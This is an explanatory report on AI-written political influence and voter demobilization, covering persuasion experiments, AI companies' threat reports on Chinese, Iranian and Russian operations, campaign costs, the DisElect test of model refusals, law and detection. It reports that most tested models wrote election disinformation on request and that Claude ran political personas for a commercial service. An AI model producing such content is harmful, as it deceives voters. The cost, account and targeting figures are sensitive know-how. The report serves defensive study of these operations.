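AI can affect behaviour as well as answers to survey questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But the AI was asking willing listeners to do something generous during a conversation, whereas a demobilizing post has to discourage people from voting days later, after friends, family and the campaigns have had a chance to change their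 minds back.

### Tailored messages and chosen audiences

Wedging depends on reaching a particular group, so it matters whether a message written for that group works better than a good general one. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), and researchers have since tested it with newer models. Simon reports that in the AI Security Institute's study of 42,000 people, tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect, while including more facts made models more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no evidence that microtargeted messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

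In the Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues, a personalised chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, one of the two leading candidates, but not among supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki. The effect on Trzaskowski's supporters disappeared without personalisation. Personalisation made no significant difference to which candidate people chose.

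Research on human-written advertising has found more evidence that targeting works. Kim and colleagues cite experiments on issue campaigns in which microtargeting made messages 70% more persuasive. They also cite a field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) on two million people, in which a digital advertising campaign had no effect on average turnout but affected some subgroups differently from others.

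Part of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of targeting as one. An operator can tailor a message's wording to its readers or choose who receives it. The AI experiments mainly tested wording, but choosing the audience can matter even if tailoring the words adds nothing. Suppose a post persuades one reader in a hundred to stay home. If it reaches 100,000 supporters of each party, both lose 1,000 votes and the margin stays the same. If it reaches 100,000 supporters of only one party, that party alone loses 1,000 votes. In 2016 the IRA used Facebook's advertising tool to choose its audiences, without needing a language model.

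Tailored wording may also matter more in wedging than in arguments about policy. A case for building more houses makes sense to almost anyone, so researchers can compare a general version with a personalised one. GPT-3's message to Christians about salvation has no obvious general version, because the argument depends on the reader's faith. An experiment on wedging would need to compare messages that draw on a group's own beliefs with general reasons not to vote, and then check who voted.

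## Has AI been used this way in real operations, and what limits it?

Operators in China and Iran have used ChatGPT to write divisive posts for American, Scottish and Irish readers, and few real people seem to have responded. The best-known use of AI to discourage voting was a phone call in a cloned voice. AI text now costs too little to limit such campaigns much, but operators still have to get it to the right people.

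### Posts for both sides

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to write, so their threat reports are the best evidence of real use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) matches text from banned ChatGPT accounts with posts on social media. Three of its cases resemble wedging, as does one in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI rates the impact of each operation from 1 (lowest) to 6.

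| Operation and likely origin | Audience | AI-written output | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncle Spam", China | Americans on both sides of the tariff debate | Posts for and against tariffs | Few or no likes for most posts on X | 2 |
| "Sneer Review", China | People following the closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency | Comments praising or attacking the closure | About 10,000 views per main-account tweet, possibly inflated | Low 3 at most |
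| Storm-2035, Iran | Latinos in the US, Scots, Irish people | Tweets from fake local residents | 150 to 350 views, no likes | 1 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Americans, overseas Chinese | Comments blaming data centres for electricity bills | Little or no engagement | 1 |

The people behind Uncle Spam often wrote for opposing sides in a single session, and OpenAI concluded that they probably wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote an ideology. They also created fake groups of US veterans who opposed the Trump administration. They asked ChatGPT for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help working out people's characteristics and affiliations. Such data could help an operation choose its audience, but OpenAI doesn't report that Uncle Spam did this.

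Sneer Review's engagement figures are doubtful because its operators produced much of the engagement themselves. They generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199 comments, so most of those were probably theirs.

The Storm-2035 operators wrote their prompts in Persian and usually asked for a dozen tweets at a time. Their fake Latino accounts criticised Trump's immigration policies, a plausible grievance, but also praised Iran's military power. One account that normally posted in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about Gaza. ChatGPT gave the operators fluent text in two languages, but they still chose odd subjects and posted from the wrong account.

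The Data Center Bandwagon operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Like the IRA, they lied about who they were but used real material, linking their posts to genuine news stories about electricity prices. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students and mothers, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to criticise the country.

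These results may make AI-assisted wedging look weaker than it is. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it caught Sneer Review early. A campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. Likes and views also don't show whether the few people who saw a post became more hostile to anyone.

### A cloned voice and the 2026 midterms

None of the four campaigns in the table told people not to vote. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It told them that voting on Tuesday would help the Republicans and that they should save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the recording. This was demobilization, but it relied on a falsehood, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

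The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's number, under telephone rules that wouldn't apply to the same message on social media. A telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He had argued that he wanted to warn people about AI, and that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not approved it.

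*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reports that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups return to old tactics for sowing distrust and discord before the US midterm elections of November 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video.

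Fact-checkers can test a smear like this, and it can work on voters of any background. No AI-written counterpart to the IRA's "Woke Blacks" post seems to have come to light in the midterms. Afterwards, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported experts' view that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and lost trust. Those effects would be a success for a wedging campaign, but they are much harder to measure than an election result.

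### Cost and accounts

In 2021 Lohn and Musser calculated that using GPT-3 to write the equivalent of 1% of all posts on Twitter would cost roughly $65 million a year. They assumed 850 million tweets a day, so 1% would be 8.5 million. At 1.5 seconds a tweet, one copy of GPT-3 could write 57,600 a day, so the operator would need about 150 copies running day and night. Computing for each copy cost about $50 an hour, or $438,000 a year. The operator would also need about 350,000 accounts if each posted once an hour around the clock.

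Few campaigns would need so much text. This hypothetical operation would produce 10.4 million tweets, as many as the IRA's entire campaign, in about 29 hours. At GPT-3's price of two cents each, those tweets would have cost about $220,000, less than the IRA spent in a week. The cost of writing was therefore already a minor obstacle for a state-backed group in 2021.

The price of producing such content has since fallen sharply. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared the monthly cost of producing ten news articles a day. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500, while Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro would cost 30 cents and Meta's Llama 3 would cost $9 on a rented machine. At Gemini's price per word, 8.5 million tweets a day would cost roughly $100,000 a year, ignoring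 the cost of processing the prompts. Small models that run on an ordinary computer, like those Olejnik tested, would avoid this fee.

The $65 million and 150-copy figures are therefore out of date, because models are cheaper and a server can now write many posts at once. But the number of accounts needed hasn't changed, since it depends on how often each account posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Instructions to a hired operator called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. At that rate, 8.5 million daily tweets would take 425,000 accounts.

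Operations also have trouble keeping their accounts. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, in which platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The surviving posts that OpenAI found had almost no engagement.

Accounts that stay online still need followers to reach many people. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The sample is small, but the comparison is useful because the tweets all came from the same prompt.

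AI can take over some of the work of running accounts. *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas. The service used it to write comments and to decide when each persona should like, share or reply to a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. Automation like this can replace many of the staff the IRA needed, but a new persona still has to attract followers.

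### Refusals, company rules and the law

A model can refuse to write the messages. To test this, Williams and colleagues built DisElect, a set of 2,200 prompts for a disinformation campaign in the United Kingdom. Half concerned false information about how or when to vote, and half concerned invented stories about members of parliament. They covered news articles, fake account profiles, posts and replies, many from a left-wing or right-wing persona. The researchers also wrote 50 harmless election questions to see whether models refused those too.

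The researchers tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Most complied with most of the prompts, and the oldest ones failed mainly by writing incoherent or off-target text. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half of the test. All three refused prompts with right-wing personas more often than prompts with left-wing ones.

Of the models that refused malicious prompts in Williams and colleagues' study, Llama 2 and Gemma also refused harmless ones, but Gemini 1.0 Pro answered them. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious about disinformation without making it useless for ordinary questions about elections. Williams and colleagues leave out the Gemini exception in their summary, where they write that the models that refused malicious prompts also refused harmless ones.

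DisElect's voting prompts were about false rules and dates rather than opinions on whether to vote, so it didn't test wedging directly. Many of its other prompts look innocent on their own, such as a request for a short profile of a right-wing resident of a certain town. Williams and colleagues argue that models shouldn't necessarily refuse these. A request for a tweet in favour of tariffs is equally ordinary, and nothing in it shows that the user will post the tweet from a fake veteran's account.

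The newest evidence on refusals is mixed. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead without it, and the user later asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. In the June 2026 cases, it refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote the comments about data centres. Another group of users OpenAI banned had generated comments that amplified anti-Jewish tropes.

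*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories when the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested them between February and August 2026. This is encouraging, but correcting a user's false belief is a different task from refusing to write a divisive opinion. None of this evidence shows how often current models would refuse CSET's wedging prompts.

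Company rules prohibit more than the models refuse. In January 2024 OpenAI barred applications that discourage people from voting, such as by claiming that a vote is meaningless. That rule would cover GPT-3's message to Christians. Anthropic relaxed its broad ban on campaign material in August 2025, but kept its prohibitions on deceptive political uses and on targeting voters. Such rules allow a company to close an account after it discovers a campaign, but they can't bind someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

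American law is narrower. It mainly addresses intimidation and false information about voting, and generally protects the opinion that voting is pointless. Even cases about false information can fail. In 2023, prosecutors won a conviction against Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Clinton supporters they could vote by text message. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because the government hadn't proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Someone who openly urged others to stay home would be even harder to prosecute.

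### Detecting the text or the accounts

Readers are poor judges of whether AI wrote a message. Williams and colleagues showed 2,340 people in Britain a mix of human-written election disinformation and items from one of the 13 models. For nine of the models, people labelled more than half of the AI items as human. The highest rates were 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both above the rate for items that humans had written.

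The participants knew that some of the items came from AI, and they saw 15 from the same model at each stage, which made repetition easier to notice. Someone who sees a single post while scrolling has fewer clues that AI wrote it. People judged 44% of AI items to be human on average when the items gave a false change to the date of local elections in London, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about members of parliament. Writing for a particular place seems to have been harder for the models, as addressing a particular audience was in HELM.

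The more often people mistook AI items for human ones, the more often they mistook human items for AI. A platform that removed whatever looked machine-written would therefore silence some real people, and it would also miss the human-written posts in a covert campaign.

Lohn and Musser saw little hope of catching bots by their writing and recommended "finding accounts and networks spewing too much content" instead. Later cases support them, because the accounts had oddities that investigators could spot however well ChatGPT wrote. Storm-2035's accounts followed far more people than followed them, and many used photographs of young women with their faces hidden, some apparently copied from Pinterest. Sneer Review's network included an account with a Korean name that commented in Urdu.

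A small, well-targeted campaign may never post too much. An operator who wants to discourage one group in one district could use a handful of accounts and write a few posts a day. The usual counterargument is that a handful of new accounts reaches almost nobody, so the operator has to buy advertisements, take over established accounts or recruit influencers. Each of these can leave evidence, such as payments or sudden changes in an account's behaviour.

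The reply is only partly convincing. One popular account can reach a large audience on its own, as Rybar's tweets showed, and Kramer needed only a list of telephone numbers. Operators can also reach people through real news outlets. Ahmed describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fictitious journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Some of the outlets published them, and a search for networks of fake social media accounts wouldn't have found those stories.

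Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, set out a wider range of defences that could apply when developers build a model, when people get access to it, when its output spreads and when readers form beliefs. A developer could make a model's text easier to detect or restrict who may use it. Platforms could work with AI companies to identify campaigns, or require people to prove they are human. Schools and governments could teach people to judge what they read. The researchers found no single solution, and every measure had practical problems or other drawbacks.

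Making models more factual would do little against a wedging message that contains only opinions. Teaching people to check claims has the same weakness, although they might also learn to ask who runs an account that claims to speak for their group. Requiring proof that an account belongs to a real person would make large networks of fake accounts much harder to build, but it could also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

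Companies have already cooperated successfully, as when OpenAI found the Uncle Spam operation after a lead from Meta. But sources quoted in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening ahead of the 2026 midterms.
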